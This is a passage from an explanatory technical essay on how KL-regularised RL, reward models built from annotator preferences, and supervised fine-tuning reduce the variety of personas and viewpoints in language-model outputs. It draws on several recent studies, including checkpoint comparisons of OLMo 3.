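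|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 88.3% | 85.4% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Teacher | 11.6% | 13.7% | 0.24% | 4.4% |
| Satirist | 0.04% | 0.86% | 10⁻¹² | 0.19% |

The analyst dominates under both penalties, as GX-Chen and colleagues would predict. But at β = 0.02, the satirist writes about one response in 500 under the forward penalty and one in a trillion under the reverse penalty. When β is small, a lower-scoring persona's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially in 1/β under the reverse. The direction of the penalty therefore matters mainly for whether the lower-scoring personas can still be sampled.

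Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar result for groups of solutions to a reasoning problem, which they call strategies. They prove that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between the best and second best, divided by β, exceeds a finite threshold. This holds for a reverse KL penalty and for one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. For reverse KL, a persona with prior weight 0.70 is certain to reach 99% once its reward lead is 3.75 times β. The analyst's lead over the teacher is only β at β = 0.1, but 5 times β at β = 0.02.

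*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to the objective, specifically to the part that maximises average reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

The mode-seeking account is still partly right, because the problem contains two reverse KL divergences. The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model. The other, KL(π‖π\*), appears in the identity for J and measures the policy's divergence from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that each gradient step on J is a step toward reducing this second divergence. Suppose a policy matches the target except that it omits a persona to which the target gives weight w\*. Its J is then only −β ln(1−w\*) below the maximum, by the calculation for dropping a persona.

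If two equally good personas each have half of the target's probability, omitting one lowers J by β ln 2, which is only 0.0007 units of reward at β = 0.001. A policy that has lost one persona therefore scores almost as well as one that keeps both, so chance in the sampling can determine whether one is lost. Once the policy stops sampling a persona, that persona contributes nothing to later updates. Losing a persona this way fits the "first solution found" explanation better than the concentrated-target one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with two equally correct answers, nearly every run ended up giving only one, which the target can't explain unless the starting odds were already extreme.

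The optimal policy explains the loss of personas whose rewards trail by several times β. It keeps the original balance between personas with equal rewards, so any loss among them must come from training.

GX-Chen and colleagues revised their abstract partway toward this position. In the first preprint, from October 2025, they played down the direction of KL and wrote that mode coverage "depends primarily on other factors", such as β and the relative scales of rewards and reference probabilities. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), omits that sentence. In its place, they explain that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

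The new abstract makes a stronger claim about collapse than the old one. In the preprint, GX-Chen and colleagues called the objective non-diverse by construction under common settings. They now add that it induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This is fair when rewards differ and β is small, since every algorithm that reaches the optimum reaches the same one. It is an overstatement when rewards are equal, because the target is then as varied among the correct answers as the reference model was. The theory seems unchanged. Their project page for the conference paper has the same optimal policy and gives the same two reasons for collapse, exponential sensitivity to reward and the persistence of reference odds.

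### When the reward is pass or fail

The reward in RLVR is usually 1 or 0. If persona i answers a prompt correctly with probability μ_i, its average of exp(r/β) has only two terms, e^(1/β) for the correct responses and 1 for the others:

$$w_i^*\;\propto\;w_i\,\big[\,1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu_i\,\big].$$

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for "styles", which cover tone, vocabulary, formatting and how closely a response keeps to an assigned persona. The paper describes RLVR as a filter for competence, because the reward ignores style but some styles lead to correct answers more often.

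The filter is much weaker than the one in the three-persona example. However small β is, the odds between two personas on a prompt can't change by a factor of more than the ratio of their success rates. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, that limit is 2, and the less successful persona's odds against the other fall by a factor of 1.4 at β = 1, 1.7 at β = 0.5 and 1.9999 at β = 0.1.

Suppose the analyst, teacher and satirist are scored pass/fail, earning 1 or 0, with success rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Their average rewards are the same as before. The optimal weights are 73.7%, 23.7% and 2.6%, and they are practically identical at β = 0.1 and β = 0.02. With graded rewards, the satirist's weight fell to 10⁻¹² at β = 0.02 because even its best response earned only 0.5. Under pass/fail scoring, its best response earns as much as the analyst's, so its weight depends on how often it writes a passing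 response.

For small β, the new weight is proportional to w_i μ_i, so by Bayes' rule it is the probability that persona i wrote the answer, given that the answer is correct. Korbak and colleagues mention a target of the same kind for a chatbot that must never curse. The target gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged.

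A persona that never succeeds on a prompt gets a factor of 1, while one that always succeeds gets e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. A persona that succeeds even 1% of the time loses at most a factor of 100 relative to one that always succeeds. On difficult problems, where some personas never succeed, the filter can be as severe as with graded rewards.

The surviving personas don't stay as they were. Oh and colleagues show that when the prompt assigns a persona with success rate μ, and training uses such prompts, the optimal policy answers correctly with probability

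$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu+1-\mu}.$$

At β = 0.1, a persona that was right 10% of the time before reinforcement learning is right 99.96% of the time under the optimal policy. The ratio of the worst persona's accuracy to the best persona's therefore moves toward 1, which Oh and colleagues count as robustness. This helps users who want a correct answer from any persona. But if mistakes are part of the character, as with a small child attempting algebra, the optimal policy keeps the child's voice while almost always getting the algebra right. Oh and colleagues also find a trade-off between robustness and faithful role-play in their experiments.

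Their model assumes that a persona prompt affects only the style of a response, and that the style and the problem together determine the chance of a correct answer. They call this a stylised assumption and grant that style and reasoning are more entangled in real outputs. The weight formula holds for any mixture of personas, so it doesn't depend on this assumption, and neither does the accuracy formula. But both formulas require a policy that can raise the probability of correct responses on each prompt separately, which is demanding.

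### One network for every prompt

The optimal policy is defined separately for each prompt, so it could halve the satirist's odds on one question and leave them unchanged on the next. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made on one question also changes the answers to others.

Suppose that on every prompt the satirist succeeds 40% of the time and the analyst 80%. Reinforcing only the correct responses to one prompt halves the satirist's odds against the analyst. If the shared parameters carry that change over to the next prompt, reinforcing the correct responses there halves the odds again. After ten such steps, the odds have fallen by a factor of 1,024.

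The penalty eventually stops this, but long after the single halving that the per-prompt formula allows. In the extreme case, the network can't make any persona more accurate and can change only how often each one appears, across all prompts at once. Each persona then in effect earns its average reward on every response, as in the graded example. The analyst's average is 0.4 higher than the satirist's, so the optimum multiplies the analyst's odds against the satirist by e^(0.4/β). This factor is about 55 at β = 0.1, or just under six halvings of the satirist's odds, and almost 500 million at β = 0.02, or about 29 halvings.

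Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. To reach the per-prompt optimum, a policy would have to recognise its correct answers before giving them, and so solve nearly every training problem it had ever solved by luck. A network that can't do this may still raise its average reward by speaking more often as the persona that tends to be right.

Whether compounding happens depends on how strongly an update for one response affects others. Huang and colleagues measured this with the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. When training reinforces response j, the log-probability of response i changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. They computed these products for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to math problems from MATH-500. Pairs of solutions that used the same method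 had substantially larger positive products than pairs that used different methods, whose products were weak or negative, so the probabilities of solutions that share a method tend to rise or fall together.

Their definition of a strategy applies within a single problem and groups solutions by method rather than voice. Persona weights would compound only if the link held across prompts. Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code is better evidence for that, because training on coding requests changed how the model answered questions unrelated to code.

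Shared parameters can also protect a persona. If the satirist does badly at algebra but earns high scores for feedback on essays, updates from the essays push its odds back up. The net effect depends on the mix of training prompts. When the mix contains only mathematics and code, nothing offsets the drop from algebra. A residents' campaigner who is unreliable at algebra could then become rarer on questions about ring roads, even though no reward was computed on them. The penalty would not directly counteract this, because J measures the KL only on training prompts.

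## Why majority viewpoints win when preferences become rewards

A program can't check the answer to a question of opinion, such as "Should the city widen its ring road?", so the reward usually comes from a reward model, which gives each response a single number. If annotators disagreed about which of two responses was better, their disagreement appears only as a small difference between the two rewards, and the optimal policy depends on that difference divided by β.

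### One score from many annotators

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} .$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of them chose A, the best fit is the gap at which the formula returns p:

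$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 51% of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(51/49), or 0.04. A 60% majority gives 0.41 and a 90% majority gives 2.20.

The same gap can describe different groups of people. Suppose that in one city every annotator is almost indifferent about the ring road and would choose the widening 51 times out of 100. In another, 51% always choose the widening and 49% always oppose it. Both cities produce a gap of 0.04, so the reward model can't distinguish indifference from a deep split. It also can't register that the 49% care more, because annotators record only their choices, not how strongly they feel.

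Such splits are common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects that both used trained annotators.

### From 51% to 98%

Putting the Bradley–Terry gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

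The policy raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, the optimal policy writes A this often:

| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

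With even prior weights, β = 1 reproduces the annotators' split exactly, because the Bradley–Terry formula sets the unit of reward so that one unit multiplies the odds by e. At β = 0.05, a 51% majority gets 69% of the responses and a 60% majority gets nearly all of them. With no penalty, the policy gives only the majority's answer, as Xiao and colleagues point out using the same 51/49 split.

A gap of 0.04 is also hard to measure. With 1,000 comparisons and an evenly divided population, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.06, so chance alone can produce a 51% majority for either side. Telling 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons of the same two views. At β = 0.01, a gap of one standard error multiplies the odds of the favored view by more than 500. The policy can therefore strongly favor a "majority" view that would have lost with a different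 sample of annotators.

### Preference collapse and the reference model's own bias

Xiao and colleagues argue that, to represent its annotators fairly, a policy should give each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With only two possible responses, A and B, the policy would write A as often as annotators prefer A to B. They want this only for prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion or taste. That restriction is sensible, because a policy that matched annotator preferences on a medical question would give a wrong dosage in 10% of its answers if 10% of annotators preferred it.

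Like the formula for the optimal policy, the analysis assumes perfect training and an unrestricted policy. It also assumes that the reward model captures human preferences perfectly, so any remaining bias comes from the objective.

Suppose the objective adds some function R of the policy's own probability to the reward. Xiao and colleagues prove that the optimal policy matches the annotators' preferences if and only if

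$$R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi},$$

where C₁ and C₂ may depend on the prompt. Neither constant affects which policy is optimal, so the essential part is −ln π, whose average is the policy's entropy. A second theorem lets R vary with the response as well, and C₁ still has to be the same for every response. The reverse KL penalty contributes −β ln π(y) + β ln π_ref(y). Its second term differs from one response to the next, so RLHF with this penalty does not match preferences, except when β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over all valid responses. No language model is uniform in that way.

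At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are the annotators' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose 60% of annotators favour the campaigner's view of the ring road, but the reference model expresses it only 10% of the time. The odds are then 1.5 × 1/9, so the optimal policy expresses the campaigner's view in 14% of responses. This share rises to about 86% at β = 0.1 and 99.7% at β = 0.05. It matches the annotators' 60% only at β ≈ 0.156. Lowering β therefore shifts the policy from the view the reference model favoured towards the view most annotators favour.

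Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the reference model gives one of the two responses almost no probability. The optimal policy then does the same, whatever the annotators think. They describe this as amplifying bias, but at β = 1 it is closer to inheriting it, because a reference split of 99 to 1 stays 99 to 1 when annotators are evenly divided. They also show that replacing reverse KL with another f-divergence (a family that includes forward KL) doesn't remove the problem, because every such penalty measures distance from the same reference model.

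To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B with RLHF on a public preference dataset of 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model. The average KL between the two, for the standard penalty, was as follows:

| Model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
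|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.53 | 1.98 | 2.23 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.17 |

A value of zero would mean a perfect match. A preference-matching penalty, designed as a remedy, lowered it to 1.57 for Llama at β = 1 and to 0.68 for OPT at β = 0.1.

These experiments are weaker evidence about viewpoints than they seem. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β before computing the target, so the target also becomes more lopsided as β falls. The comparison therefore can't detect the kind of amplification that turns 51% into 98%. It mostly detects the influence of the reference model. Llama had moved very little from that model at β = 1 (the reported KL was 0.01).

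Comparing individual responses also doesn't show whether a viewpoint has collapsed. The reference model's relative probabilities for a pair were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that response length is responsible. If each token has a probability of about 0.4, a response with 50 extra tokens is nearly 10²⁰ times less likely than the shorter one, even if both come from the campaigner and argue for the same thing. Testing for collapse would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express a viewpoint, which the experiment doesn't do.

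### Annotators who prefer familiar text

Personas with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other under the optimal policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that equally good responses often don't earn equal rewards, because annotators favour text that feels familiar, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. The researchers base this argument on findings in cognitive psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect (people come to like what they encounter often) and the tendency to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

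They model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where r_true is how useful the response really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt and cancels. The reference model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Substituting this reward into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

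Among equally useful responses, the policy raises the reference probabilities to a power γ greater than one, which has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. If the engineer and the campaigner each had one stock answer, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the engineer's share would rise to 94% at γ = 2 and 98.5% at γ = 3.

Personas with more varied wording lose more probability in the sharpening. If a persona has prior weight w spread evenly over n different responses, each response has probability w/n, and the persona's total after sharpening is proportional to n(w/n)^γ. At γ = 2 this is w²/n. If two equally useful personas start with equal weight, but one has 10 responses and the other has 100, the first ends up with 91% of their combined probability.

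*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating. They measured each response's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two base models, then fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to predict which response in a pair was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. A second regression on all 28,283 pairs, which controlled for correctness, gave estimates of α from 0.46 to 0.49.

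The regression coefficient of 0.57 has to be divided by the response length before it is used in γ = 1 + α/β, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 200-token responses, α is 0.57/200, so γ is only 1.06 at β = 0.05. Without the division, γ would be 12.4.

Even so, the bias can substantially reduce a persona's odds. Suppose the campaigner's responses are on average 0.2 nats per token less likely than the engineer's under the base model, about a third of the standard deviation of the differences in the matched pairs. The campaigner then receives 0.114 less reward (0.57 × 0.2), which cuts its odds by a factor of about 10 at β = 0.05.

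Matching answers on correctness does not control for other kinds of quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct, and this would appear in the regression as typicality bias. *HelpSteer* (2023) warns that all annotators for the dataset's first release were based in the US, so their ratings probably reflect American ideas of what is helpful.

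*Verbalized Sampling* also runs a broader test of five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence because the pairs weren't matched for quality, and one dataset's labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to typicality bias in the data, whereas earlier explanations attributed it to the algorithm. But their formula also gives the algorithm a role, since the exponent depends on both α and β, and a larger β would weaken the effect. They are right that a better reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the annotators' taste more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more comparisons wouldn't help either, because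 the bias is in the population of annotators and persists as the dataset grows.

### Which viewpoints gain

Training favors the political side that most annotators prefer or that already has high probability under the reference model. The mathematics is the same whether that side is left-wing or right-wing, so finding out which it is takes measurement.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early test built from US public opinion polls. The paper compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups on topics from abortion to automation. The mismatch between models and groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when a prompt steered the model toward a particular group. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left. The models poorly reflected the opinions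 of some groups, including people aged 65 and over and widowed people.

OpinionQA shows which views models ended up with, but tracing how they got there requires comparing training stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined both the training data and the models, focusing mainly on OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published the data for each stage. The researchers used other language models to classify sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and to detect whether they supported or opposed positions on eight policy issues.

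They then gave each model 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They sampled 30 answers for each combination of six wordings of the statement and 12 versions of the instructions, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on an issue runs from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
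|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Post-training data contained less political content than pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. Stances were significantly stronger in the SFT documents than in the pooled pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and in the DPO documents on three. Both sets had stronger stances on expanding the welfare state and on a liberal society.

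The models generally supported a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They generally opposed free-market economic policy, restrictive migration policy and restrictive financial policy. Most of them had hardly any stance on law and order. Every version of OLMo 3, including the base model, leaned the same way on each issue and differed only in how strongly. So in this model family, the left-leaning positions were already present before post-training, in a weaker or less consistent form.

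This pattern is consistent with training strengthening whichever side is already ahead, but it doesn't directly test the reward mechanism. OLMo 3's final RL stage used mostly mathematics and code, and Ceron and colleagues did not analyse its data, so their comparison covers SFT and DPO, not RL against a reward model of opinions. Each correlation rests on eight issues, and the researchers stress that the correlations don't establish causation. If a model doubled the strength of every stance, its correlation with the data would also stay the same, so we can't tell from the similar correlations across stages whether the range of opinions narrowed.

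### A shifted average or a narrower range

A model's average opinion can change without a loss of variety, and the reverse is also possible. If a model that answered 1 half the time and 5 half the time on a five-point scale began answering 3 every time, it would lose all its variety but keep the same average. If a model went from an even mix of 1, 2 and 3 to an even mix of 3, 4 and 5, its average would rise by two points with no loss of variety.

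With only two possible answers, the average answer and the variety of answers change together. A policy that goes from 60/40 to 98/2 has moved its average toward the majority and lost most of its variety. Researchers who report only the average might call this a political shift, although the model has just become more consistent about a view it already favoured. Ceron and colleagues' stance score has this ambiguity, since a higher score means more consistent agreement.

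There is good evidence that narrowing happens independently of any political lean. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts the gap between log-probabilities exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Sampling at temperature 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Yet the same models could describe the right distribution when asked.

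Researchers who simulate a survey by calling such a model many times would get nearly unanimous answers and might blame a gap in the training data or a social bias. The paper argues that the more immediate cause is how instruction-tuned models sample. This could also explain some of the extreme results on opinion polls. According to Xiao and colleagues, Santurkar's team found that models often gave the dominant opinion over 99% probability.

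Narrowing isn't universal, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some combinations of model and dataset produce outputs more varied than the target distribution.

Many of these studies rely on fixed answers, which critics say measure a language model's opinions poorly. People rarely ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and the choice can depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. Ceron and colleagues used 72 versions of each statement to reduce the influence of any single wording.

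The objection matters most when comparing a base model with its post-trained version, because base models often fail to follow instructions. Pythia, a base model in Ceron and colleagues' study, gave so many invalid answers that its correlation with its training data (0.66) wasn't statistically significant. Suppose a base model supports a policy with a true stance of 0.6 but answers at random half the time, so its measured stance is 0.3. If post-training teaches it only to answer properly, its measured stance doubles with no change in opinion.

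A model's free-text answers can also disagree with its multiple-choice answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on one side of value questions and found that some of them stopped choosing the other side's option but could still argue for it in free text.

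## Which stage of training removes the variety

Nobody can tell from a finished model's answers alone which stage of training narrowed them, and the first widely read diagnosis of mode collapse in language models got the stage wrong.

### The early case against RLHF

In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus published a post now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. It compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, the base model. Given the question "are bugs real?", the tuned model generated nearly the same answer every time, that there was no single answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. Given a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

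Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became usefully varied. Janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of a response and let the model continue, but the model usually returned to the same ending, in one case word for word.

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Janus later learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, then changed the title and added a correction at the top. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. In the follow-up's early experiments, this supervised model collapsed more than RLHF models did, and some RLHF models produced more varied outputs than their base models.

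RLHF remains a possible cause even after the correction, and janus doesn't claim otherwise. The original post also describes two policies that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model. One wrote every summary to the same template, including the same misspellings. The other was rewarded for positive sentiment and learned to steer any story toward a wedding party. Paul Christiano described this second policy to janus from his time at OpenAI. So at least two kinds of training can remove variety.

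Kirk and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF reduces variety both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. Other researchers attributed sameness in stories to DPO, or sameness in reasoning to SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) object in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that these studies didn't separate the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

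### Thirteen checkpoints of OLMo 3

To separate them, Karouzos and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint from the end of each training stage. They compared the base model and three families of models trained from it, for a total of 13 checkpoints.

- Think reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, then RL with checkable rewards on about 105,000 prompts.
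- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of RL follow.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions apply RL directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics and coding to news summaries, short stories and contested questions. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only the final answers.

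They measured variety in four ways. For the main measure, a separate model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between pairs of responses to the same prompt. A score of zero means all 16 responses have the same meaning. The second measure converts the same distances into an effective number of different responses, from 1 to 16. The third counts distinct words and phrases, corrected for length, and the fourth uses a classifier to estimate how much the responses contradict each other.

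The table gives the change at each stage on the main measure, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Think keeps | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct keeps | RL-Zero keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% | 93% |
| PRISM (contested topics) | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% | 95% |
| WildBench (users' requests) | −52, −2, +6 | 52% | −61, −2, −1 | 35% | 89% |
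| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −66, −13, 0 | 21% | −8, −48, −12 | 33% | 99% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% | 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% | 95% |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT, before any RL. Instruct's losses are more spread out, but its SFT figure combines a fall and a partial recovery. Instruct's SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, where average variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level. It rose to 62% as the model trained on broader data, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RL.

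None of the RL in this study used a KL penalty. The largest loss of variety happened without RL or a reverse KL penalty, so neither can fully explain it. DPO is the only stage with a reverse KL term, because its loss function is derived from the same objective as RL with a KL penalty, which is reward minus penalty. DPO removed 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left by then.

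The loss is easy to miss when looking only at wording, because the trained models phrase much the same answer in many ways. On story prompts, the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of 16.

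RL-Zero's 93% may partly reflect how little most of these runs changed the model compared with the full recipes. On GSM8K they were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, as expected, since no reward concerned stories. But the longer of the two code runs raised accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its responses there were slightly more varied than the base model's. RL can therefore teach a model a lot without a general loss of variety.

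Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning caused the loss of variety. They report that variety didn't recover on any task at any stage. That is true for PRISM, where the score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 (the base model scored 0.408), but not for summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, where the score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. A judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so the added variety may consist largely of summaries that are bad in different ways.

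### Contested questions

Both full recipes kept only 22% of the base model's variety on the PRISM prompts, which come closest to the ring-road question. Nearly all of the loss came from SFT, and DPO took another 11 points in Instruct. The effective number of different responses fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Think lost slightly more variety on XSum's news summaries (80%) than on PRISM, and much less on WildBench (48%), the other test of value pluralism. This does not fully fit the claim by Karouzos and colleagues, who cite PRISM and TruthfulQA, that Think's steepest losses were on value-laden tasks.

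Responses with similar meanings can still express different viewpoints. On the contradiction measure, a score above 1 means the responses to a prompt contradict one another more than they agree. Think scored 1.04 on PRISM, close to the base model's 1.09, while Instruct scored 0.95. Think might still take different sides in similar language, but Karouzos and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from incoherence, where the model contradicts itself without holding any position.

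The broader SFT data helped very unevenly. Karouzos and colleagues found that it recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. Recovery was 89% on TruthfulQA but only 13% on PRISM and 12% on WritingPrompts, and variety on WildBench fell further. Recovery on contested questions may have been weak because the added teachers were also assistants. Several assistants may explain a misconception in different ways but still give the same careful overview of a political dispute.

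### How much of the loss is wrong answers

Some loss of variety is harmless because training can reduce variety by removing wrong answers. A model that gives seven different answers to an arithmetic problem, for example, is more varied than one that always gets it right. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all responses and then among only the correct ones. Any part of the decline that appears in the first measurement but not the second came from removing wrong answers.

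They attribute about 17% of the loss of variety on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, to the removal of wrong answers, compared with 36% to 43% in mathematics and over 90% on HumanEval, a coding test. But the base model rarely solved a HumanEval problem, so its correct answers there are a small sample. For MBPP, another coding test, they attribute 62% to wrong answers, but their tabulated average scores imply 35% to 38%, so the share due to wrong answers may have been swapped with the remainder.

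Neither the engineer nor the campaigner gives a wrong answer to "Should the city widen its ring road?", so any loss of variety on that question can't be attributed to training removing wrong answers.

The GSM8K results are a more direct test of the theory. During Instruct's RL stage, accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, but variety among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. Every correct answer earned the same reward and there was no penalty, so any mixture of correct answers would have scored equally well. The loss of variety therefore has to come from how training proceeds, not from the objective.

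### What the study can't settle

Distance between meanings is an imperfect measure of persona or viewpoint. Essays for and against widening a ring road may score as close together because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary, while two essays on the same side may score as far apart if one discusses traffic counts and the other a grandmother's garden. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect that the range of outputs has narrowed, but not which perspectives were lost.

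The comparison between Think and Instruct also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two families differ in their prompts, in whether the examples include reasoning, and in their starting points, because Instruct's SFT retrained a model that had already collapsed. In places, Karouzos and colleagues carefully write that the location of the collapse "co-varies with data composition". Their advice to draw SFT data from many teachers is plausible, but they didn't test it by training otherwise identical models on data from two teachers and from ten.

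All the models have 7 billion parameters and come from one family. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 slightly understates the loss of variety, because the base model is meant to run at 1.0, where its output is somewhat more varied.

### How a mass-covering fit can remove a persona

SFT did most of the narrowing, even though it minimises forward KL, which people call mass-covering. The mass it covers is that of the training examples. The loss contains no reference to the base model, so it does nothing to preserve a persona that wrote none of the examples.

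Return to the base model that answers the ring-road question as the traffic engineer 80% of the time and as the residents' campaigner 20% of the time. Suppose that every SFT example comes from the engineer, with the same range of responses that the base model gives him. The forward KL from the data to the model is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{engineer}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{engineer}}(y)}{0.8\,\pi_{\text{engineer}}(y)}=-\ln 0.8\approx 0.223\text{ nats}.$$

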